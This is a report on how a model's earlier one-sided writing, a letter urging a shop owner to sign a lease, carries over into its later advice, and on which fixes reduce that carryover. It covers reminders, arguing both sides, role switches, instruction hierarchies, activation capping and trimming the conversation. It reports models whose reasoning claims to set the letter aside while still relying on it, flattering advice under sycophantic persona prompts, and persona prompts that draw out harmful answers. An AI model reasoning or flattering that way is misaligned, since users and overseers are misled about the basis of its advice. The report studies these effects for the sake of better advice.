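Mistral Small 3.2, one of the five open models, shows how this can happen. In a side experiment, Zheng and colleagues presented the reports as the output of a software tool instead of as a document from the user. The gap between the two reports was then close to zero, even though each made Mistral about 13 points less cautious than it was without a report. Averaged over the five models, the change of presentation cut the gap from about 50 points to about 19, more than either reminder did. That comparison used a single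 question format. The researchers also changed the order of the messages along with the label, so the label may not account for the whole reduction.

### Letting the model think first

A model with time to reason may still not correct for the letter's influence. Zheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off and on, without either reminder. Turning thinking on increased the effect of reading about successes from 31.3 points to 54.8. The effect of reading about failures went from −24.4 to −30.2, a change that could be due to chance.

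The researchers also read 48 of the model's written chains of reasoning. All of them used the report to support a recommendation, and 25 did so after acknowledging that it was limited evidence. In one case, the model was deciding whether a caption sheet needed a second proofread. It noted that the report showed a correlation rather than a strict rule, then used it to justify publishing after one reading.

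The examples come from one model, and nobody had told it to disregard anything, so thinking might still help when an owner combines it with a clear instruction. But they are a reason not to trust a line such as "setting my earlier letter aside" in a model's reasoning, because the model can write that and still rely on the letter.

### Telling the model the neutral answer

Nobody knows the neutral answer in the lease example, but it is known in an experiment from *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025). Ten models each debated a copy of themselves on policy questions over three rounds. After each speech, both sides privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Since the two sides were identical, their ratings should have averaged 50.

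In ordinary self-debates, average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. In another set, the researchers told each debater that it had "exactly a 50% chance of winning", and average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Both sides ended above 75% in 35% of the ordinary debates, but in none of the debates with the added statement. Even so, the models' confidence still rose above the figure they had been told was correct.

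The average rise was seven points, but the change varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3-mini and Alibaba's QwQ-32B finished where they started, at about 50%. Half of the average rise came from two models that had started too low. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 36% to 54%, which brought it closer to the correct figure, and Qwen-Max went from 43% to 62%.

The study also measured the models' estimates of their chances of winning, rather than their advice. The models gave these estimates while still in role, between speeches for an assigned side, and nobody asked them to step back and say which side was right. The researchers had told them to think of the estimates as bets. One model wrote that the debate was very close, then decided to bet above 50 to show its confidence. An adviser who has left the debate might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

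### Asking for the other side

Prasad and Nguyen also tested a version of "consider the opposite", and it worked better than most of the instructions above. They told the models to think through why they would win "but also explicitly consider why your opponent could win". Confidence rose about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11 points in ordinary self-debates. The models still finished 20 points too confident, about 5 points less than without the prompt.

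The baseline problem recurs with a second prompt, which had the models reason from a different perspective. Confidence rose by only 5.7 points, about half the usual amount, but it began at 71.0% and ended at 76.7%, slightly higher than in the ordinary debates. The models were no better calibrated at the end, although the smaller rise alone makes the prompt look helpful.

Researchers studied this idea in people before trying it on AI models. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) cites an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which participants estimated a fact, considered how they might be mistaken, and estimated again. Combining the two estimates improved accuracy far more than combining two estimates made without that step. Hills asked GPT-4o about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily or less happily when they have more options, and then asked "could you be wrong?"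 The first answer described the effect as established, while the second included the failed replications and the small average effect. Hills ran each example more than ten times, with consistent results, and found similar behaviour in Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models.

These examples show that a model can leave relevant objections out of its first answer even when it is able to raise them. They don't show that its final judgment improves, because Hills did not score any final judgments. Every example also began with a flawed answer. A model might list doubts about a good answer just as fluently, and could then talk an owner out of a sound lease.

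*Let's Argue Both Sides* (2024) had models generate arguments for and against the possible answers before choosing one. On two datasets about social bias, this beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons. Larger models did not always improve, and some did worse. The result shows that arguing both sides can reduce bias, but the models had not written a one-sided piece beforehand, so it does not show that the method can undo an argument already in the context.

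These results are plausibly better because the model doesn't have to estimate how much the letter influenced its answer. It would need that estimate to ignore the letter, but when it writes out the opposing case, the new arguments can influence the answer in the same way as the old ones. The owner can also check whether the model's list of objections includes the structural repairs clause, whereas nobody can see whether a model has really ignored a letter.

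The shop owner could therefore ask for the strongest reasons to sign and the strongest reasons not to, each tied to a clause or a figure, before asking for a recommendation. This seems safer than asking only for objections to the letter, which could push the advice too far the other way. It also keeps the rent comparison under consideration, whereas the model might discount it if told to disregard the earlier conversation. Christian and Mazor note that, in earlier studies, prompts that reduced bias often made models less sensitive to relevant information too.

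### The comparison still to be run

None of these experiments measures how telling a model to reassess changes its advice after it has written a letter. The Putin essay experiments by Lehr and colleagues come closest, but every conversation in the main studies included the instruction, so those studies cannot show how much it helped.

Research on a different bias, in a version of GPT-4o, gives little reason to expect that telling a model to be neutral will work. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told the model that it was either ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and it favored whichever one it was told it was. Adding "you should be neutral and unbiased" to the system prompt made little difference, and the answers under the two identities were still 3.8 standard deviations apart.

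The missing test would be simple to run. It would need four groups of conversations, with letters for and against, each with and without the instruction. Two more groups with no letter, one with the instruction and one without, would show whether the instruction itself shifts the baseline. With 50 conversations per group, as in the first Putin study, the test would take 300 conversations, a third of the number in the second study.

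## Declaring a new role in the system prompt

The shop owner can try to switch the AI's role by typing "now act as my adviser", but that message carries only a user's authority. The operator can make the change in the system prompt. For example, a company that runs a service for commercial tenants might start the chat with the system prompt "You write persuasive letters for tenants" and change it to "You are an impartial adviser on leases" when the owner asks whether to sign.

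### What the switch changes and what it leaves

The operator can make this change between any two replies, because the application sends the system prompt and the conversation again with every request. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write a model's reply as

r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

where f is the model, p is the system message that assigns a role, h_{t−1} is the conversation so far, and u_t is the user's new message. A role switch changes p. The letter is part of h_{t−1}, so it stays in the context word for word.

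Replacing the system prompt leaves no trace of the old one in the new request, so the context reads as if an impartial adviser had written the one-sided letter. The owner's request for something to convince the partner is still there and partly explains the slant. But the letter could carry more weight if it appears to come from an adviser rather than an advocate.

Where the developer's interface allows it, the operator can instead keep the old prompt and insert a higher-priority message after the letter to announce the new role. The context then shows which role produced which text. Natangelo (2025) argues in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, a conceptual framework with no experiments, that an AI system should explicitly signal a change of approach. An inserted message does this, unlike a silent replacement of the prompt, but there appears to be no published test of which method leads to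 better advice.

### Ranked instructions and unranked arguments

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes one way to train a model to rank the system prompt above the user. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite half of the user prompts in their training data to conflict with the system prompt. They rewarded the model they were training only when it followed the system prompt, rejected the conflicting part of the user's request and still helped with the rest.

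*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to follow the higher-ranked of two instructions if they conflict, and both if they are compatible. It ranks five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool outputs. The ranking does not include the model's own earlier replies.

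*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the conversation history below the user and above tools. But it distinguishes a message from any instruction the message contains, and notes that a message may contain no instruction. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction as the smallest command in ordinary language that influences what the model does.

By these definitions, most of the lease letter is not instructions. "The corner position will bring in passing trade" is a claim, so it cannot conflict with "You are an impartial adviser on leases", and the ranking does not apply to it. Because the ranking does not determine how much the model should believe an argument, the model can obey the adviser prompt completely and still give the corner position too much weight.

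The ranking may help with the owner's original request, because that was a command. If the model is still following it and trying to make the lease sound good, an adviser prompt conflicts with that request and should override it. An operator could also add a command about the argument, such as "give no weight to persuasive text earlier in this conversation". The model would then have a high-ranking instruction to discount the letter, but it would still have to estimate the letter's effect, as it does when a user gives the same reminder.

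Models do not always follow the ranking, even when two commands plainly conflict. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews several benchmarks, including IHEval from 2025, which covers system messages, users, conversation history and tools. Models performed much worse on IHEval when instructions conflicted, and stating the ranking in the prompt helped little. So adding "this message outranks everything below it" to the adviser prompt probably won't help much.

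### An agent that lost its role

A system prompt can still strongly affect which character a model speaks as, even when the conversation stays the same. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an accident with "Paul", a personal agent that ran continuously on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Between conversations, Paul received automated "heartbeat" messages that prompted it to check for tasks. In February 2026, after a series of these messages, the user sent an ordinary greeting on Discord. The agent replied that it could not send messages there and referred to Paul as someone else.

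The failure occurred because the software running the agent added the persona to the system prompt when a session began, but not when the session resumed. In one check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, while the conversation history stayed intact. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away, but in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident, the failure never occurred.

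This accident made it possible to change the role without changing the history. In the main experiment, the agent received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats and then a message from a person. Some sessions had the persona in the system prompt on every turn, and others had it only on the first. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the channel it was on, or answered with the code meant for heartbeats. Follow-up experiments replaced the heartbeats with a conversation or put the persona back.

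| Before the person's message | Persona in the system prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | On every turn | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | On the first turn only | 37 of 40 failed |
| A conversation rich in details about Paul | On the first turn only | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
| Persona removed, then restored | Present again for the message | 10 of 10 recovered |

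In another five sessions, Fraile Navarro removed and restored the persona within a single conversation. All five agents went from treating Paul as a third party to speaking as Paul. This is close to an operator's role switch, since the system prompt changed while the earlier turns stayed in place.

In the rich conversation, however, the agent went on speaking as Paul even though the persona was no longer in the system prompt, because the recent conversation supported it. A long letter arguing for a lease might support the advocate's role in the same way. If an operator only deletes the advocate prompt, the model could therefore keep acting as an advocate, so stating the new role outright seems safer. The comparison between the rich conversation and the heartbeats is imperfect because they differed in both form and content.

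A normal-sounding reply was also poor evidence that the role was back. When the user contradicted a failing agent, 13 of 37 resumed ordinary conversation. Fraile Navarro then asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 identified mainly as Paul, compared with all 17 agents whose persona had stayed in the system prompt. Fraile Navarro revised the coding scheme behind these counts after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar split, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

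The lesson for operators is to send the adviser prompt with every request. The developers of OpenClaw, the agent software in this case, later made that the default after someone else reported the same fault. But Fraile Navarro tested one model on one type of agent software and scored who was speaking. The agents did not have to judge anything they had previously argued for.

### Whether a new speaker gives a new judgment

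A system prompt can change advice when there is no earlier argument in the conversation. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to models under pairs of opposed system prompts. In one example, a user planned to sell a house without an agent because a neighbour had said that the paperwork was easy and buyers were honest. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, called the plan excellent when prompted to endorse whatever the user wanted, and advised caution when prompted to be candid and name the most serious risk. A second model checked 750 pairs of answers for this contrast between flattery and candour, and accepted 727.

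These prompts included instructions as well as a role. The flattering one told the model to agree with the user and leave out any risk, so the advice changed largely because the model followed that instruction. An adviser prompt might change the lease advice just as easily if it specified which risks to raise. But each answer came from a context with no earlier letter, so we can't tell from these pairs whether the candid prompt would overcome the influence of one.

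Li and colleagues created these pairs to remove a persona from a model permanently by editing its weights, the numbers set during training. They tested the edit in five-turn conversations, keeping the flattering prompt active throughout and the model's own replies as history. On a scale where 100 means no sign of the persona, the edited Llama scored 99.5 on the first turn and 95.0 on the fifth. The instructions for writing these conversations also called for a version of the last question that would work in a fresh chat. Comparing the answers to the two versions would show how much the history mattered, but the paper reports results only for the conversations. Even that comparison would not test a role switch, because the system prompt would be the same in both.

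A more useful experiment for the lease puts a system persona and a one-sided text in the same context. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 short news items about American policy disputes, each with evidence for both sides. They asked models for an opinion on each item, sometimes after a user had argued for the left-wing or right-wing position. In one part of the study, the system prompt also gave five models a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning persona. Three other models scored the replies from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

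Fu and colleagues found that the persona explained between about 11% and 25% of the variation in where a model stood, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's opinion or background moved the model from its starting point. The effects of the persona and the user's signals were mostly additive.

If an adviser prompt works in the same way, it will change the advice without removing the tilt. Suppose the operator's new prompt makes the model more cautious and lowers every lease score by 0.5. With the invented scores from the start of this report, stance carryover would be

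C = (5.2 − 0.5) − (3.4 − 0.5) = 1.8

This is the same as before the switch, so residual carryover is 1, even though the score after the favourable letter has fallen from 5.2 to 4.7.

Moving a text to a different level of authority did not remove its influence either. In the main experiment, the system prompt contained the user's background and the user's message contained their opinion. In a smaller test on two models, Fu and colleagues moved the background to the user's message and the opinion to the system prompt, and both texts still had a clear effect. This fits the view that a text can influence a model whatever the rank of the message that contains it.

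Across 13 models with no assigned persona, the share of replies that omitted one side's facts or arguments also rose, from 9% without a user opinion to 28% with one. The shop owner might similarly get a list of considerations that leaves out the repairs clause. An adviser prompt that requires the model to cover the costs of every major clause would address this more directly than one that only calls the model impartial.

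A real role switch might do better than this experiment suggests. The personas were mostly partisans, and even the centrist one was a type of voter rather than a professional adviser. The one-sided text came from the user, not from the model in an earlier role. Each test was a single exchange, so no model switched roles partway through, and the experiment could not have detected a benefit from leaving the advocate's role.

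### How long a declared role lasts

A role can also fade while its system prompt stays in place. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave seven models personas such as HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so they could measure the effect of length without writing a new conversation for every question.

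The models kept less and less of the persona's knowledge, style and personality, and their answers became more like the ones they gave with no persona. The persona faded more when the user asked for practical help than when the user interviewed the character. The dialogues all fitted within the models' context limits, so the persona prompt had not been cut off.

This is compatible with the finding that Paul stayed in role in every session with the persona in the system prompt. Paul's tests lasted at most 15 heartbeats and checked for obvious failures, such as treating Paul as someone else, while the longer dialogues measured finer details of character. Dialogues of more than 100 rounds are also longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. A chat about one lease would rarely last long enough for this to matter much.

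In a very long chat, fading could weaken an advocate persona before the owner asks for advice, but it could also weaken the adviser persona that the operator declared afterwards. Either way, the model would drift towards its ordinary behaviour, which is probably closer to an adviser's than an advocate's. But even after the model drops the advocate's manner, the advocate's letter remains in its context and could tilt its advice, as the Putin essays tilted the ratings of an assistant with no assigned persona.

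None of these experiments replaces an advocate system prompt with an adviser prompt and then measures the advice, and apparently no published study does. Such a test would start with letters for and against the same lease, written under an advocate prompt. It would then ask the model whether to sign, either keeping that prompt or replacing it with an adviser prompt. As with the reassessment instruction, it would also need two groups with no letter, one under each prompt.

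### Resetting the role inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can try to restore its usual role without writing a prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this with activations, the numbers that make up a model's representations. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the average activations for each role. For each model, they then subtracted the average across the roles from the average for its normal behaviour as an assistant. The difference is a direction, the Assistant Axis, which they use to measure how far a model has moved from its default role.

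Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on this axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer of the model, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the minimum. The formula changes nothing unless the position is below τ, in which case it moves the activation up to τ and leaves its other components alone. The researchers applied this to several neighbouring layers at once, for example 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B.

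The researchers tested capping on prompts that assign a persona in order to get harmful answers. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no overall loss on four tests of general ability. This is strong evidence that capping can partly undo a role from inside the model. But a biased opinion on a lease would not count as a harmful answer in their experiment.

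Capping might also have little to correct in the lease example. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to their default role when helping with writing or code, and moved away mainly in emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Requests to write in a particular voice could also move them, so a letter in the owner's voice may have some effect. But a model's position depended far more on the user's latest message than on its own previous position. A plain question such as "should I sign it?" might therefore bring the model most of the way back to its assistant role without a declared switch. Any remaining bias would then have to come from something else, such as the arguments in the letter.

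Someone who runs an open-weight model can apply capping after finding the right axis, layers and minimum for that model. An operator who uses a closed model through its developer's API cannot, because the API doesn't give access to the activations. The developer would have to build capping into the service, but the operator can change the system prompt with a line of code.

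## Clearing or trimming the conversation

Deleting text can remove the letter from the context, which an instruction or a role switch cannot do. A developer can leave out any part of the conversation when the application resends it. The shop owner can only open a new chat or, in apps that allow it, edit an earlier message, which starts a branch without the turns that followed.

There appears to be no published experiment in which a model writes advocacy, someone deletes it from the conversation, and the model then gives advice. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as repeated questions, series of verdicts, maths problems and ordinary chats.

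### What text survives each cut

Suppose the lease chat is a little longer. The owner pastes the lease, mentions that similar units rent for about 15% more, and asks what the repairs clause means. The model explains the clause. Then the owner asks for the letter to the partner, and the model writes it. The owner's third message is "should I sign it?" The table lists what the model would read along with that question after each kind of cut.

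| Cut | What stays | What goes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | Nothing | Lease, rent figure, explanation, request for the letter, letter |
| Keep only the user's turns | Lease, rent figure, request for the letter | Explanation, letter |
| Keep only the last exchange | Request for the letter, letter | Lease, rent figure, explanation |
| Drop only the advocacy | Lease, rent figure, explanation | Request for the letter, letter |

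An owner who deletes the whole conversation before asking "should I sign it?" has to paste the lease in again, because the AI needs it to answer, and may forget the rent figure. Keeping only the user's turns leaves the owner's slanted request in place.

Keeping only the last exchange is the worst way to trim the conversation here, because it removes the document and keeps the argument about it. Software that drops the oldest turns when a chat gets too long can have the same effect, even if no one intends it.

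Dropping only the advocacy gives the best result in the table, but it depends on how the owner wrote the messages. In the original example, the lease, the rent figure and the request for a letter were all in one message. Deleting that message would delete the facts too, so someone would have to edit it instead.

### Zero carryover by definition

Most experiments on conversation history use the answer from a fresh context as their baseline, as Geng and colleagues did when they measured belief shifts. By that measure, clearing the conversation always works. Let A₀ be the average score the model gives the lease in a fresh context. After clearing, the model reads the same text whichever letter it wrote, so both averages become A₀:

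C(after clearing) = A₀ − A₀ = 0

Residual carryover is therefore also zero, for any model and any letter. The only thing left to test is whether the application removed everything, including any stored notes about the user. Bias from earlier turns is measured against a fresh context, so a report that a fresh context eliminates that bias only restates the baseline.

This doesn't show whether A₀ is a good rating of the lease. An experiment can answer that kind of question only if it uses tasks with known answers. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses 48 such tasks per model to compare success at the last turn with and without the model's earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 68.8% of tasks with its replies in the context and 89.6% without them. Mistral-7B, a small model, went from 6.3% to 35.4%. Llama 4 Scout also did better without its replies, but the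 difference, about 10 percentage points, could be due to chance.

Mistral tended to fail by asking for more information at the last turn if its earlier requests for information were still in the context, but it answered when those requests were left out.

### Models that copy their earlier replies

Two groups of researchers call this kind of persistence inertia. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied problems in which the user adds or corrects information over several turns. They had GPT-4o rate how closely a model's final answer followed the reasoning in its previous reply. The resemblance was strong in most cases, and about equally so whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models apparently reused their earlier reasoning regardless of its quality.

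GPT-4o also traced the source of each wrong final answer. It attributed more than 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies that either contained an error or had become misleading as new information arrived. The rest were new mistakes in the last turn. Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that the model usually solved when it received all the information at once, so these percentages do not apply to problems that are hard in any format.

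*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. When a model wrote the tenth word of a reply, for instance, it gave unusual weight to words around the tenth position in its previous replies, as if they were a template. As the conversation grew, more of the model's attention went to its own replies and less to the system prompt. Trimming the history might therefore give an adviser prompt more influence.

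Wan and colleagues then tested three ways of handling history on eight tasks for AI agents, including mazes, online shopping and strategy games. One kept everything, and another kept only the latest six rounds. The third let the history grow to 12 rounds, cut it back to the latest round, and repeated the cycle. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Keep everything | Keep the latest six rounds | Clear periodically |
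|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Clearing does better on average, but GPT-4o-mini scored higher with its full history on two of the eight tasks. Old rounds can contain information that the agent still needs.

Unlike the earlier replies in these experiments, the lease letter was never an attempt to answer whether the owner should sign. Inertia could still affect the form of the advice, and removing the letter prevents the model from using it as a template. A recommendation modelled on the letter would open with the rent and the corner position and mention the repairs clause in passing, even if the model's overall assessment had not changed.

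### The lean of a fresh answer

Clearing the conversation does not remove a model's default lean. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, measured this lean by putting the same multiple-choice question to a model 30 times in separate fresh contexts. They then asked it 30 times in a single conversation, where the model could read its previous answers. They shuffled the order of the options throughout. The B-score of an answer *a* is the difference between the two frequencies:

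B(a) = P_single(a) − P_multi(a)

When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a random digit, it chose 7 in about 70% of fresh contexts. In the single conversation it used every digit about equally often, so the B-score for 7 was about 0.6. The researchers asked about each of nine topics in several ways, requesting a random choice, an opinion, an easy fact or a hard one. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave its favourite answer, averaged over the topics.

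| Kind of question | Fresh contexts | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Hard factual question | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Opinion | 0.89 | 0.68 |

Most questions had four options, so 0.29 is close to an even spread. The lean in opinions started stronger and fell less, and in one case it did not fall at all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to vote in an imaginary election between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, it kept choosing Biden, whether or not its earlier answers were in the context. When they asked it to pick one of the two at random, it favoured Biden in fresh contexts but split its choices about evenly when it could see its earlier answers.

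Advice about a lease is more like an opinion than a random digit. If a model tends to warn against long leases, the owner could open ten new chats, get the same warning in nine of them, and mistake this agreement for evidence.

Vo and colleagues suggest that a lean that persists when the question is repeated is a genuine preference, and that one that disappears was an artefact of asking only once. An even spread of answers is correct for random digits, but for advice it may only mean that the model avoids repeating itself, and an adviser who alternates between "sign" and "don't sign" is no use to the owner. These results show that a fresh answer can have a strong lean, but not that an answer given after several others is better. The eight models date from 2024, and current models may lean differently.

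### Why a partial cut may leave most of the bias

Removing half of the advocacy may not remove half of its effect. The evidence comes from a 2026 experiment on AI judges, models that give verdicts on one item after another. The 63 items were pieces of code to approve, online comments to moderate and meals to rate as healthy or not. Twelve models judged each item in a fresh context and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts on other items. The earlier verdicts were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. The experiment took 84,088 calls.

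The average shift from the fresh verdicts was small (d = −0.17), but the model's usual verdict flipped in 15.3% of the comparisons. The shift was larger on items where the model's fresh verdicts varied most from run to run (d = −0.36) than on items where they were always the same (d = −0.15). An owner is most likely to want advice on a lease that could go either way, which is where a model would be easiest to sway. Larger models were often less affected than smaller ones from the same company, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still shifted by −0.17 each.

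Five earlier verdicts shifted the answers about as much as 50. In a follow-up with two small models, the researcher placed five negative verdicts in a history of 50, with the other 45 evenly split. The answers shifted by 36 percentage points when the five came at the start, 39 when they came at the end and 38 when they were spread throughout. When nearly all 50 verdicts were negative, the shift was 39.

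Balanced histories did not return the models to their fresh verdicts either. After an even mix of yes and no verdicts, the shift was −0.33, the same as after mostly negative ones. To test whether any earlier text would cause a shift, the researcher replaced the balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers for two small models. The shift fell from 30 points to 5 on GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 on Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the shift therefore came from the models having made earlier judgments.

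The direction of these shifts is less clear than their size. The experiment's summary describes models moving towards whichever verdict had been more common. But elsewhere it defines a negative score as a move away from that verdict, and the overall average is negative. When the researcher measured the probability of "yes" directly in the two small models, both mostly negative and mostly positive histories made them more likely to approve code.

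A second team also found that earlier judging made models more lenient. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, tested models that check worked solutions for errors. In some runs, the context already contained a completed audit of another solution and the resulting repair. Compared with other text of the same length, this reduced false alarms on correct solutions by 9% to 25% in all 15 combinations of model and wording. In the model that allowed the cleanest test, false alarms fell further when the earlier audit had reported an error. If the model had simply copied the earlier verdict, it would have raised more false alarms.

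If the direction of the bias is this hard to predict, an owner can't correct for it by mentally adding or subtracting a point. Deleting the advocacy that causes it is safer, and the results on length and position suggest that deleting all of it is better than deleting part. If the model drafted ten versions of the letter and the owner removes the oldest five, the remaining five might tilt the advice nearly as much as all ten did.

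The balanced histories are relevant to having the model argue both sides. Writing letters both for and against the lease could close the gap between the two assigned sides, because both groups of conversations would then contain both letters. But the advice might still differ from A₀, perhaps because so much evaluation has made the model more or less lenient. Whether this difference makes the advice worse depends on how good A₀ was.

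These are inferences from a different task. The earlier verdicts in the experiment concerned other items and did not argue for a position on the item being judged. Every history also had at least five verdicts, while the owner's chat contains one long letter about the lease in question.

The subject of the earlier turns seems to matter too. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tracked whether refusals, flattery and made-up facts persist from one reply to the next. They added the probability that a behaviour recurs after a reply that shows it to the probability that it stays absent after a reply that doesn't. A total of 1 means the previous reply has no influence. The totals averaged 1.31, with about 1.6 for refusals, 1.1 to 1.3 for flattery and 1.1 for made-up facts.

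The carryover weakened when the researchers shuffled the questions so that consecutive ones were unrelated. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with the history, since similar questions are often similarly hard and a model may fail on both for the same reason. But if topic does matter, turns about the owner's holiday plans can stay in the chat, while any that argue about the lease should be deleted. Changing the subject for a while would not replace deletion, because asking "should I sign it?" brings the conversation back to the subject of the letter.

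### What the cuts cost in answer quality

Trimming a conversation can also delete useful text. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how removing history affects replies in real conversations. They took 350 chats of 5 to 10 rounds each from two public collections and had Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 answer the users' later messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one the same model gave with the full history. One of the researchers checked 80 of these comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 92.5% of them.

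| What the model received with the new message | Quality compared with full history |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Much worse on all four models |
| All the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Modestly worse overall, comparable on one model |
| The last exchange | Comparable on three of the four models |

The researchers also tried replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary, which often worked better than keeping the full text.

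Partial cuts reduce quality so little because many messages don't depend on much history. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as self-contained requests that a model could answer without any earlier turn. In a separate analysis, about 40% referred to nothing earlier than the exchange just before them. That explains why keeping the last exchange did so well, since people often ask a model to revise what it has just written. In the lease example, the same cut keeps the letter and removes the lease, so a method that preserves quality in ordinary chats can be wrong for separating advocacy from advice.

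"Should I sign it?" is not self-contained, but "it" is the lease, which the owner supplied. Huang and colleagues describe similar conversations, in which a user pastes in a long passage and asks a series of questions about it that the model can answer without its earlier replies. Keeping only the user's turns should therefore do little harm to the lease advice, unless the owner relies on something in an earlier reply, such as the explanation of the repairs clause.

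The main comparison probably overstates how much the advice would suffer if the owner dropped the model's earlier replies. The replies in its histories came from the original chats and were written by other models. When the researchers used the tested model's own replies instead, dropping them often made no difference, and DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better without them. The owner's chat also contains the model's own replies, because the same model wrote the letter and gives the advice.

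One reason is that the old replies did some harm. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for "context pollution", meaning errors or habits that spread from one reply to later ones, and it flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used one method of charting data and later asked for a different method. The new code wrongly kept a setting from the first method.

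To test whether the length of the history was to blame, the researchers replaced the earlier replies in 96 flagged cases with unrelated text of the same length. The pollution disappeared in every case. Some of it would probably have disappeared on any second attempt, since models vary from run to run, but that is very unlikely to explain all 96. In one run, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, although the researchers had put it there. The model apparently treated any text in its own turns as its own work.

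GPT-5 rated these replies on general quality and relevance, and nobody measured bias. A reply could have won by being clear and complete even if it continued the slant of an earlier letter. The study therefore shows how much trimming lowers reply quality, but not whether it makes advice less biased.

### Separating the letter from the request

The method in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) could measure part of that benefit. The researchers replay the user's messages from a finished conversation, replace every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and have the same model regenerate the last reply. Because this also shortens the history, they test the effect of length separately. Their conversations involve tasks that a user reveals bit by bit, with no advocacy.

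For the lease, an experimenter would replay conversations that request a letter in favour and conversations that request one against, with "Acknowledged" in place of both letters. Suppose the model then rates the lease 4.8 after the favourable request and 4.3 after the hostile one, compared with 5.2 and 3.4 when the letters are present. (These scores are invented, like the earlier ones.) Residual carryover is

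R = (4.8 − 4.3) / (5.2 − 3.4) ≈ 0.28

In that case, keeping only the user's turns would remove 72% of the tilt, and the remaining 28% would come from the request itself.

If the experimenter deletes the requests as well, removing all of the advocacy and nothing else, the two groups have identical text and the carryover is zero by definition, just as it is after clearing the conversation. But the model still has the lease, the rent figure and the explanation of the clause.

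Finding all of the advocacy is difficult. Huang and colleagues trained a filter that determines at each turn whether to keep the model's earlier replies. With GPT-5.2, it preserved over 99% of the performance of full history while using 87% of the text. But the filter learned from judgments of quality, so it wasn't trained to remove a well-written letter. It also keeps or drops all the earlier replies together, so removing the letter would also remove the explanation of the repairs clause.

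An owner or developer can trim a short chat by hand. They would delete the letter and any later remark that takes its side, such as "great, that's convincing". They would also delete the request for the letter, except for any facts the request contained. The letter may also contain a real point that nobody had noticed, such as an option to end the lease after two years. The owner can check that against the lease and add it to the question as a plain fact, along with any drawbacks the letter left out.

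## Summaries and stored memory

An owner who trims a chat by hand chooses what to delete. With compaction, the model that writes the summary chooses what to keep.

### How compaction works

Compaction exists because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a conversation crosses a threshold set below the model's limit, Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary. The summary then replaces the history, and the conversation continues. If the conversation grows too long again, the next summary builds on the previous one.

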